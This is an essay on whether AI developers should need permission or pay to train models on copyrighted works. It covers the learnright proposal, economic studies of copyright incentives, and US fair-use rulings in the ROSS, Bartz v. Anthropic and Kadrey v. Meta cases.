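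These intuitions are closer to Martial's complaint than to a modern publisher's. They give little guidance about training, because a developer does not claim to have written *Sandman Slim*. But users of its chatbot usually can't tell which authors' work shaped a given sentence, and people who care most about credit may object to that even if the developer has paid.

### Is training like reading?

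Many people who defend unlicensed training compare it to reading. Anyone may borrow a novel, learn from it and write a rival. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2020) argue for treating machines the same way. If the law forbids the copy a computer needs to read, they argue, copyright owners gain control over facts and ideas that are supposed to be free to everyone. For example, an engineer training a self-driving car needs to know that a photograph shows a stop sign and has no interest in the photographer's choice of lighting. They would generally treat copying as fair when the copier wants only the parts of a work that copyright does not protect.

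Lemley and Casey would apply this principle to people as well. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, an appeals court ruled against a company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles to keep in their files or take into the laboratory. Lemley and Casey think the copying could well have been fair, because the scientists wanted the data and not the prose.

Their argument is weaker for generative AI. They wrote before ChatGPT, and many of their examples were systems that recognise things rather than create them. They accepted that fair use becomes a "much tougher" question when a developer trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the system learns from her expression and may compete with her. They thought the learning itself might still be fair, since people also learn music by singing other people's songs. They worried more about what the system would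 produce. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) goes further, arguing that the law should regulate only a model's outputs, not the works it learns from.

Brauneis replies that human authors do not learn for free. Someone who wants to keep a novel at hand for inspiration cannot photocopy the library's copy and take it home, even if nothing she writes will ever resemble it. One survey found that American households own an average of 114 books, and Brauneis assumes that people bought the vast majority of them lawfully. He answers the claim that *New York Times* reporters never paid Ernest Hemingway's estate for teaching them to write short sentences by saying that some of those reporters surely bought a Hemingway novel.

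This reply supports paying authors only the price of a book. Many people borrow books or buy them second-hand, and nobody pays extra for learning from one. By this standard, Anthropic acted roughly like an ordinary reader when it bought printed books to scan, but not when it downloaded pirated ones. The blogger giovanh, who opposes giving anyone a right to control learning, likewise argues that anyone who can lawfully view a work may learn from it, but that wanting to learn does not entitle a company to a free copy.

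Brauneis also doubts that training is equivalent to reading. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words in three months. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read that many. He argues that copyright law restricts performances and displays less than copies because people forget most of what they see and hear. If everyone could memorize a page at a glance, showing someone a book would be like giving them a copy, and legislators would probably have written different rules. Human readers also remember which books they loved and may buy the author's next one.

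Scale does not by itself make an act wrong, since someone who reads quickly wrongs nobody. But governments have good reason to regulate trawlers more strictly than people with fishing rods, because trawlers can empty a bay. Reading does not use up books, just as lighting one candle from another does not dim the first in Jefferson's example, so the fishing comparison works only if training uses up something else. That is most likely authors' income, if models trained on their books produce cheap substitutes. The objection from scale therefore depends mainly on whether training harms authors and whether they write less as a result.

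### The learnright proposal

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose creating a new right instead of extending an existing one. Under a "learnright", copyright owners could license or refuse the use of their works to train AI, while people would stay free to learn from whatever they read. They justify this on the grounds that AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) describe the freedom to learn as a bargain that depended on human limits, since no one person could take in thousands of artists' work at once and produce variations on it.

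This proposal avoids the mistake in the argument from history because it openly asks for a new rule to deal with a new ability. Its supporters also appeal to fairness. In *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training*, Eastwood reports their complaint that US AI companies use other people's work without paying but accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of stealing theirs. This is a good charge of inconsistency, but it does not show which position is right, because the companies could become consistent by dropping their accusation against DeepSeek instead of paying authors.

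The learnright is a property rule, so the government would not set a price. Authors would have to register their works to get the right. Brokers could then sell licences covering many works, as the American music society ASCAP does, and auditors would check what developers had trained on. Registration would greatly reduce the number of owners a developer had to find. But an author who objects to AI and has never heard of the register would have no protection. Because Malone and Pasquale describe the learnright as a seventh exclusive right within copyright, requiring registration could also conflict with the Berne Convention's ban on making foreign authors register.

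RightsTech also warns, in *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, that a broker representing every major news publisher could charge whatever it liked, and that start-ups might be unable to afford the best data. Models that already exist may pose a further difficulty. Jefferson's letter shows that he thought it unjust to make people pay a new price for machines they had lawfully built before the law changed, and developers could say the same about their models if courts find that their training was lawful.

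Defining "learning" may be the hardest problem. The 2025 proposal includes no statutory text, and RightsTech notes that it does not specify whether the right would cover fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of works). An illustrator might fine-tune a model on a hundred pictures she admires and use it to sketch ideas for her own paintings. She could have studied the same pictures in a library without permission, but legislators would have to decide whether she needs a licence to fine-tune a model on them.

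## Do exclusive rights lead to more and better works?

If copyright exists to encourage new works, as the US Constitution says, governments should extend it to AI training only if the public would gain more from the extra works than it would lose from higher prices and blocked uses. Politicians argued about copyright in these terms long before economists had data. In February 1841 the historian and MP Thomas Babington Macaulay, in *A Speech Delivered in the House of Commons*, called copyright "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers".

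### Macaulay's trade-off

Macaulay accepted copyright as a tax on readers because good books require people who write for a living. He thought the only other way to support these writers was patronage, which would make them dependent on ministers. But a monopoly makes books expensive, so he wanted copyright to last no longer than necessary.

Macaulay was opposing a bill to extend copyright to sixty years after the author's death. He argued that sixty years of monopoly cost readers three times as much as twenty but hardly encourage an author more, because few people work harder for money that strangers will receive long after they die. His example was Samuel Johnson, who had been dead for 56 years. Under the bill, a bookseller would still have owned Johnson's works, and Macaulay might have had to pay five shillings for *Rasselas* instead of sixpence. He doubted that the prospect of such a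 long copyright would have made Johnson work harder.

Suppose a book earns £100 a year in royalties for as long as its copyright lasts, and its author dies thirty years after publication. At 5% interest, a copyright that ends twenty years after the author's death is worth about £1,826 on the day of publication. One that ends sixty years after death is worth about £1,975, only 8% more, although readers pay another £4,000 in royalties over the extra forty years. (The £4,000 is not discounted as the author's income is, which is reasonable if legislators care equally about present and future readers.) Most books stop selling much sooner, so the longer term usually gives authors even less encouragement than this.

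Supporters of the bill said it would help authors' families, and cited John Milton's granddaughter, who lived in poverty. Macaulay replied that a bookseller was enforcing a supposedly perpetual right to *Paradise Lost* while she needed charity. The Commons rejected the bill by 45 votes to 38, and Parliament passed a shorter extension the next year.

Macaulay had no measurements of the tax or the bounty. Economists have since estimated parts of both from natural experiments, in which war or an accident of legal drafting changed the rules for some works but not for similar ones.

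### Opera in Napoleonic Italy

Italian states adopted copyright at different times, partly because Napoleon's armies reached some before others. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares opera production in states with and without copyright. It finds that copyright significantly increased the number of new operas. Their quality also rose, whether measured by immediate success or by lasting popularity.

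This is the best historical evidence that exclusive rights encourage creation. The timing of a military victory has little to do with composers' plans, so demand for copyright in states with thriving opera houses is unlikely to explain the whole result. A plausible mechanism is that a composer who can charge for revivals has more reason to write an opera that lasts.

But French rule changed more than copyright, and some of those changes may have helped theatres. Composers could also move from a state without copyright to one with it. That would lower output in the first state and raise it in the second, so comparing states can overstate the gain for Italy as a whole. The main comparison is also between some copyright and none, so it provides little evidence on whether a long copyright term works better than a short one.

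### Book prices after 1814

In 1814 Parliament gave every new book at least 28 years of copyright, even if its author died too soon to qualify for the Statute of Anne's second term. This doubled the term for books by dead authors but added much less for books by living ones.

In *Dead poets' property*, Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018) used this difference to study prices and found that doubling the term was associated with a roughly 50% increase in book prices. A longer monopoly made it easier for publishers to sell an expensive edition to eager buyers first and make everyone else wait for a cheaper one. With a shorter term, a rival could publish a cheap edition sooner.

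The result supports Macaulay's claim that monopoly makes books expensive. It measures only the cost to readers, because dead authors could not respond to the longer term by writing more. Publishers might have used some of the extra income to pay living authors, but a study of prices cannot show whether they did.

### German science books in wartime

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights as enemy property and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2016) describes how publishers bid for six-month licences and reprinted the text exactly, since most American scientists could still read German. The publishers paid royalties, which the government collected for the original owners. A publisher that charged too much risked losing the next licence to a cheaper rival.

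The prices of 319 chemistry and mathematics books fell by an average of 25%. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry had cost $2,000, and the American reprint cost $400.

Biasi and Moser then asked whether scientists made more use of the cheaper books. They compared citations by authors writing in English, who benefited most from the programme, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. They also used Swiss science books as a control group. Swiss scientists were leaders in these fields too and wrote mostly in German, but Switzerland was neutral, so its publishers kept their American copyrights. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports their final estimate that each reprinted book received about 0.2 more English-language citations a year, an increase of 67%.

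Libraries explain much of this, because many poorer libraries in the West and South acquired the reprints, while Swiss books stayed concentrated in a few wealthy collections. According to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*, places within 25 miles of a reprinted book produced almost 0.8 more mathematics PhDs per year after 1942 than before.

The reprints lowered prices, but they also replaced imports that the war had cut off, which may account for some of the gain. By mid-1941 the US government had stopped payments to Germany, and the Nazis had forbidden publishers to ship books before buyers had paid for them.

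The study also can't show how compulsory licensing affects the supply of new books. The average book was almost six years old when the programme began, so its author had already done the work. Even a permanent programme might not have discouraged many scientists, who often write for reputation and can live on a university salary rather than royalties. Biasi and Moser cite evidence that scientists accept lower wages to do research, and suggest that popular novelists may respond more to money.

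Still, the wartime programme is the closest of these historical cases to payment without permission, and it led scientists to build more on the books. Training also builds on earlier works, although a model draws on millions of books at once rather than the few a mathematician uses.

### Book sales after Google's scanning

Authors often fear that free copies will replace sales. *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) tested this with books that Google scanned at Harvard's Widener Library. All were out of copyright, so anyone could read them online in full. The scanning took more than five years and mostly went shelf by shelf, so a book's position in the library largely determined when Google scanned it.

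Nagaraj and Reimers compared print sales of 9,204 books before and after scanning, with unscanned books as a control. Scanning increased sales by 4.8%. Only less popular books gained, which suggests that readers found forgotten titles through Google's search and then bought them. An earlier version of the study, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (2019), put the gain at about 35%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. That version also found that loans within Harvard fell, probably because readers there could already find the books through the catalogue and some switched to the free scans.

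About half of the increase in sales came from new editions, which publishers could issue without a licence because the copyrights had expired. Only the copyright owner could do this for a recent novel.

The result does little to support developers. Google's search showed readers the title of the book it had found, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel can produce a similar story without mentioning it. Authors cannot expect the same extra sales unless developers find a way to send readers to the books.

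### How photographers responded to AI training

The most direct evidence on training comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 it released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and three colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with others whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that afterwards the photographers in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave the site.

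The effect grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors. The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4%.

These photographers may have shared less without creating less. Many also posted on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly. It would probably have fallen if they had given up photography. The public still lost out, because other people can't use pictures that stay on a photographer's hard drive.

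The photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which bars AI training. This finding is the most relevant to whether payment would satisfy creators, but it is ambiguous because Unsplash+ offers both money and a ban on training, and the researchers did not ask photographers about their reasons.

PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* describes a January 2026 survey of members of the Association of Photographers, a British trade body. Of those who replied, 58% said they had lost work to AI, and the average loss was £34,900. Members had an average of 9,000 images on public view, down from 14,000 in 2025, a drop the association attributes to fear of scraping. According to cizucu (2026), a photography website, more than 85% thought that training should require prior consent, and over 98% wanted compensation for past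 use.

Photographers who had lost work had more reason to answer, so 58% is probably too high for the profession as a whole. PhotoWorkout also mentions gains in income, which it attributes to the remaining photographers taking on more commercial jobs.

Even an accurate figure for lost work would not show how much photographers lose from unlicensed training. A company that needs a picture of an office may use an image generator whether its developer scraped photographs, licensed them or took its own. A right to refuse protects photographers' income only if refusals make such generators worse, more expensive or less common. If enough other photographers agree to license their work, those who refuse may lose the same commissions and receive no fee.

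Counting works also becomes a poor test of copyright once machines can make them. By May 2025 almost half of the images on Adobe Stock, a large picture agency, were AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Buyers had far more pictures to choose from, but photographers sometimes waited more than two months for their new images to appear, up from a few days.

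### Does AI remove the need for incentives?

*Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if machines can supply good works cheaply, the public may no longer need copyright to get them. Copyright addresses the problem that works are expensive to create and cheap to copy, but a model can write a new poem for about one cent.

Goldstein and Salib argue against a right over training. They say poets need no protection from training while Anthropic's model Claude writes bad poetry, because people will keep paying for human poems, and that once Claude writes good poetry, the state has no reason to protect human poets. They would use a universal basic income to help artists who lose their jobs, because customer service workers also lose jobs to chatbots and have no copyright to protect them. They do not want to abolish copyright in books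 yet. In October 2025 they judged that models still wrote far worse novels than the best human authors, so readers should still have to pay for copies.

The dilemma leaves out models that are good enough to take some of an artist's income but not to replace her best work. cizucu reports that the first assignments to disappear are those for which photography is not essential. If such jobs support a photographer while she works on something more ambitious, the public could lose the ambitious work before a model can produce work like it. How much this matters depends on how many artists finance their work this way, which the survey figures do not show.

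Models may also need new human work to learn from, and Esade warns that their quality could suffer without a steady supply of varied material. Goldstein and Salib accept part of this objection. They grant that poetry would stagnate if models could outdo poets in every existing style but could not invent a new one, because poets would then have no incentive to invent styles. In that case, Gwern's claim that competition pushes artists to do better would hold only if artists could earn something from a new style before models learned it.

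Goldstein and Salib answer that developers can hire people to produce the new work they need, as they already do for much of their training data. This should work for material that a developer commissions and keeps private, but it works less well for novelists and reporters, who have to publish to reach readers. Once a work is public, every developer can copy it, so each would rather let another pay the author. Copyright was meant to solve this same problem among rival printers.

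Recorded music offers a partial precedent. A review that Nagaraj and Reimers quote found that almost all empirical studies attribute a substantial fall in sales to file sharing. Yet a 2012 study that Biasi and Moser cite found that the quality of recorded music rose after the file-sharing service Napster appeared. One possible reason is that recording and distributing music became cheaper at about the same time. This gives Goldstein and Salib some support, because creators can keep producing good work on less income if their costs fall too. But file sharing copied musicians' songs without producing new ones to compete with them.

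For existing works, incentives are a weak reason to require payment. As Gwern points out, hardly anyone before late 2022 expected generative models to become this good this soon, so the fear of unpaid training cannot have stopped people from writing. Richard Kadrey wrote *Sandman Slim* without any promise of income from AI, and paying him now is too late to encourage that book. Payment might encourage his next book if it persuades him that developers will have to pay for that one too. Apart from incentives, writers of older works may deserve compensation because developers treated them unfairly.

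### Which right fits the evidence best?

The evidence best supports a fairly short exclusive right over the sale of copies. The Italian results suggest that some copyright encourages good work, while the British results show that extra years raise prices. A long right has the weakest support, since its extra benefits arrive so late that authors barely notice them. None of the studies identifies the best length, and the Berne Convention's minimum term rules out a short right in any case.

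The evidence about training is thinner. Photographers on Unsplash shared less after the site released their work to developers, which shows that free use can reduce the supply of works. The wartime licences show that a payment right can spread the use of existing works and still earn their owners money. A payment right for recent works therefore suits the aim of encouraging new work better than a veto lasting a century or more. But no study has tested whether payment alone would keep creators publishing. A short veto might do so more reliably, since most of the photographers surveyed wanted to be asked first.

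The effect of payment would also depend on who received it. Paying people who are still writing or taking photographs could lead to new work. If most of the money went to companies that own old catalogues, users of AI would, like Macaulay in his *Rasselas* example, pay more for works that the authors would have produced anyway.

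## What have US courts decided about training?

Congress has not said whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works without permission, so US judges have to decide under the doctrine of fair use. In June 2025 two trial judges in California ruled for developers that had trained language models on books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's text. The search tool competed directly with the product whose text the company had copied. That makes the results fairly easy to reconcile, but the judges' reasons are harder to reconcile because they disagreed about which of an author's losses the law should count.

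### The four factors

US fair use law goes back to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about George Washington's letters. Jared Sparks had published them in a twelve-volume edition. Charles Upham then wrote a two-volume life of Washington and took 353 of its 866 pages from Sparks. Justice Joseph Story asked why Upham had used the letters, how much he had taken and how valuable it was, and how far the new book would reduce the old one's profits or "supersede" it. Story wrote that a reviewer could quote a book at length to criticise it but not to replace it, and he ruled against Upham's publishers.

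Congress wrote similar questions into the Copyright Act in 1976. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) lists them as four factors: why and how the defendant used the work, what kind of work it is, how much the defendant took and how important that part was, and how the use affects the work's value and potential market. The statute does not assign weights to the factors. The second usually helps a novelist, because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. The third counts against a developer that copies whole books, unless its purpose requires it. The first and fourth factors decide most cases.

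Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less the other factors matter. In 2023 it took a stricter view in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith's photograph could have served the same purpose, so the Court held that the first factor favoured her, despite Warhol's distinctive style. Developers rely mostly on the 1994 decision, and copyright owners on the 2023 one.

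### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to find court rulings. Anyone may copy the rulings, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of each point of law. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to answer plain-English legal questions with passages from about ten million rulings. Its software only retrieved existing text, so it was not generative AI.

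Judge Montgomery-Reeves's appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how ROSS trained its software. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from rulings. The writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant so that the software could learn which passages answered which questions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the memo questions but differed from the underlying rulings. The trial judge compared the texts and found that ROSS had plainly copied 2,243 of those headnotes.

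Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The dispute was therefore partly about the power to refuse. A company has good reason not to license its material to a rival that would use it against the company, and a rule letting ROSS use the material for a set fee would have taken that choice away.

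The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use to a jury in 2023. He reversed himself in February 2025, writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). ROSS appealed, and the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. The two courts agreed on every fair use factor except the amount copied.

| Factor | Trial court, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
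|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Thomson Reuters: commercial and not transformative | For Thomson Reuters: "minimally transformative, at best" |
| Nature of the work | For ROSS | Slightly for ROSS: the headnotes were published and largely factual |
| Amount | For ROSS: its users never saw the headnotes | For Thomson Reuters: ROSS took more than it needed |
| Market | For Thomson Reuters: harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for training data | For Thomson Reuters: ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw |

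ROSS's main argument was that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS used them only to train its software. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit accepted this as "arguably" a slight difference, but gave more weight to the purpose both products shared, which was to help researchers find relevant law.

The court also found that the precedents ROSS relied on differed from its case. Google had scanned whole libraries, but its search engine had a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them. Software companies had copied rivals' programs because they had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free rulings but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

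The disagreement over the amount matters for other developers. Bibas had counted only what ROSS made available to the public, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, and ROSS's users saw no headnotes. A chatbot that never repeats the books it was trained on would also do well under that test. The Third Circuit instead asked how much ROSS needed to copy. ROSS pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and saw no need for ROSS to copy any.

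On the fourth factor, ROSS's lawyer told the judges in June that "there is no market" for a single headnote, according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). The court looked at the market for Westlaw as a whole. ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

Five months before the ROSS ruling, the same court sided with UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, including technical standards written by a private organisation. UpCodes copied the standards word for word, but it did so to tell people what the law required, and the organisation had not proved that it lost sales. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. The two cases suggest that the Third Circuit gives more weight to whether a product replaces the original than to how much its maker copied.

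### Two readings of the ROSS ruling

*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to authors' work, argues in its subtitle that the court "gets merger wrong and does a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express the idea in it. The merger objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors have to state a point of law accurately, in 800 characters where possible, and generally follow the court's own language. But the trial judge had removed the headnotes that stayed closest to the rulings, and the remaining 2,243 showed that editors could phrase the same points differently. The objection also does little to help developers that train on novels, since the same plot can be told in many different words.

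The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, drew a lesson for chatbots in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The court's method does create a risk for developers. If judges focus on the purpose of the finished product rather than the purpose of training, a novelist can argue that a chatbot that writes thrillers has the same purpose as her thrillers. She would also start in a better position than Thomson Reuters, because the second factor would favour her.

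That argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, which also writes software, translates letters and answers questions about tax. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's product was not generative, used relatively uncreative material and competed with Westlaw more directly than the products in the larger lawsuits compete with the plaintiffs' works. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expected other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

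### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's various copies as separate uses and reached different results for them.

Alsup held that the copies Anthropic made for training were fair use and called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival authors. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

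He also excused Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, because each digital copy replaced a printed one, saving space and making the text searchable.

Alsup ruled differently on the more than seven million pirated files Anthropic had kept in its library, which included books it had decided not to use for training. He held that building such a library was a separate use, and that each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) praised the ruling as nuanced and summarized it in its headline as finding training fair use but building pirate libraries "not so much". The claims over the pirated copies were due to go to trial, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

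If other judges follow Alsup, a developer could train on a published book for the price of one copy. It could buy a second-hand paperback of *Sandman Slim*, scan it and train on it without paying Kadrey, since authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales. The developer would not need his permission, and he could object only if it stole the copy or its model reproduced his text.

### Kadrey v. Meta

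Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court also ruled for the developer, though with obvious reluctance, in the case that the comedian Sarah Silverman, Kadrey and eleven other authors had brought against Meta.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. As PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, this meant that the authors had to win decisively on market harm. He considered three arguments that training might hurt them, and called the first two "clear losers". The first was that Llama might repeat their books, but even with prompts designed to extract text, it produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors had lost licence fees for training, which he refused to count as market harm.

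The third was market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books that copy no sentences from the originals. Chhabria thought this argument would often win, but expected the harm to vary with the kind of work. People who want a novel by a famous author will probably still buy it, but AI-written mysteries could keep readers from discovering the next Agatha Christie. However, Kadrey and the other authors had barely raised the point and offered no useful evidence, while Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales. The decision bound only the thirteen authors in the case, who in Chhabria's view had made the wrong arguments, and he stressed that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

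The judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta had talked to publishers about licences before it downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training, so the training's transformative purpose counted in their favour. He thought the source could still matter if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the authors had not shown that they had. The ruling did not cover a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

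The difference comes partly from the facts. Anthropic had kept books it did not plan to train on, which made its library look like a collection for general use. Under Chhabria's approach, a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it has a reasonable defence. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

### Should a flood of competing works count?

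Chhabria criticised Alsup by name for "blowing off" the most important factor. He said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. Brauneis makes a similar point about scale.

Alsup's position has long-standing support in copyright law. If a novelist studies Kadrey's books and writes a hard-boiled fantasy that draws away some of his readers, no court would count the lost sales as harm, because the new book uses only his ideas and style. It is hard to see why lost sales should count against a developer whose output is equally free of copied expression. Chhabria answers that the developer, unlike the novelist, made unlicensed copies of the books in order to compete. The fourth factor concerns the effect of "the use", which in this case is the copying.

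Another objection concerns who should be able to sue. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed a brief supporting neither side in the pending lawsuits against OpenAI. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) calls individual rights "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms described as 'market dilution'". If Meta had left *Sandman Slim* out of the training data, Llama would write almost exactly the same fantasy novels, so Kadrey cannot easily blame his losses on the copying of his own book.

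Sag's point is a strong reason not to award Kadrey damages for lost sales, but a weaker reason to ignore dilution when deciding whether the copying was fair. The Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so a court can consider the combined effect of copying every novel. Otherwise a developer could defend copying a million books by showing that copying any one of them made no difference.

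Proving harm may be the bigger problem. Like the photographers who lost work to AI, authors would have to separate the harm caused by unlicensed training from the harm that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright works would have caused anyway. Chhabria's theory could therefore be hard to use, even though he expected it to succeed often. It should be easiest to use in genres where readers care little about who wrote a book and companies already sell many AI-written titles.

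### The Copyright Office report

The U.S. Copyright Office had published its own view in May 2025, a few weeks before both rulings. It said that some training would be fair use and some would not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office thought that training a model for research or analysis is likely to be fair if the output doesn't compete with the works. But it thought that a company goes beyond "established fair use boundaries" if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing material, especially if it got the works illegally.

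In its report, the Office rejected the defences that training is non-expressive and that it is like human learning, for much the same reasons as Brauneis. It accepted market dilution as a legitimate concern but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". No court had yet applied the theory to training, and Chhabria became the first judge to endorse it. The Office has expertise, but judges are free to adopt only the reasoning they find persuasive.

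The Office also considered whether Congress should set a price. It advised against a compulsory licence for now and preferred to let voluntary licensing develop without government intervention. It suggested that Congress consider extended collective licences, like those in the Nordic countries, if the market failed for some kinds of work. The Office thus favoured requiring developers to get permission before most training that is not fair use.

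### When does a lost licence fee count as harm?

The fourth factor has a problem that lawyers call circularity. Suppose Kadrey would have charged Meta $500 to train on *Sandman Slim*, and Meta trained on it without paying. If training needs permission, he lost $500, and that loss counts against fair use. If training is fair use, Meta owed him nothing, so there is no lost fee to count. A court can't use the missing $500 to decide whether training is fair use, because it is a loss only if training is not fair use.

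The problem is older than AI. If a court counted the fees an author might want to charge critics for quoting her in hostile reviews, it would never find any quotation fair. But if it ignored every lost licence fee, it would overlook real losses, such as those of a novelist whose book a studio filmed without paying. Judges therefore need a reason other than the lost fee itself to include a market or leave it out.

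Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Alsup accepted that a market for such licences might develop but said that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. Chhabria said that counting the lost fees would be circular. He pointed instead to dilution, a harm that does not depend on whether a fee was owed. If a reader buys an AI-written thriller instead of a human author's, that author loses a sale whether or not the developer needed a licence.

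In the ROSS case, Bibas counted harm to the market for training licences. He wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", even if Thomson Reuters had never used the headnotes to train its own tools (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). This reasoning is nearly circular, because almost any owner can describe a potential market for almost any use. In the post *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) found little explanation of why the case differed from earlier ones that had excused copying for analysis, except that ROSS's search engine worked much like Westlaw.

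On appeal, Judge Bove asked ROSS's lawyer about the market for AI training. The finding that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw does not depend on the answer. Thomson Reuters loses money when a law firm cancels its Westlaw subscription, whether or not ROSS owed a licence fee. Sales lost to a substitute are the hardest kind of market harm to dispute, but few authors can show them. Llama, for example, is not a substitute for the novel *Sandman Slim*.

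The Copyright Office took a middle position. It would count lost fees where owners already sell training licences or are likely to start, but not where licensing is impractical.

| Decision or report | Lost training fees | Harm that does not depend on a fee |
|---|---|---|
| ROSS, trial court | Counted | Lost customers for Westlaw |
| ROSS, Third Circuit | Not needed for the finding of harm to Westlaw | Lost customers for Westlaw |
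| Bartz | Not counted | None from training; lost sales from pirated copies |
| Kadrey | Not counted, as circular | Dilution, but the authors had no evidence |
| Copyright Office | Counted where licensing is practical | Lost sales and dilution |

The Office's test resembles one that the federal appeals court in New York adopted in 1994, in the *Texaco* case about photocopied journal articles. That court counted lost fees only in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Publishers had already set up an agency to sell photocopying licences, so the lost fees counted against Texaco.

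The *Texaco* test turns a legal puzzle into a factual question, but it gives both sides odd incentives. Owners can strengthen their legal position by selling a few licences, even cheap ones. A developer that buys licences to avoid a lawsuit helps create the market that makes it unlawful for others not to pay. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief in the OpenAI lawsuits that "robust licensing markets" for training already exist, citing agreements with news publishers, record companies and a picture agency.

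Sag disputes that these deals prove much. He argues that developers buy some licences only to get access to material or avoid litigation, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The point about access is reasonable for a news archive behind a paywall, because a developer would pay for the files even if training required no licence. It is less convincing for a novel sold in bookshops. A developer that pays far more than the cover price for such a book is paying for permission or for protection from a lawsuit. Those are hard to tell apart, because a developer would have little to fear from a lawsuit if training were clearly lawful.

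His second point supports unlicensed use of web pages and forum posts more than of books, since a few companies publish most bestsellers. A court could accept both points and count lost fees for only some works in a dataset.

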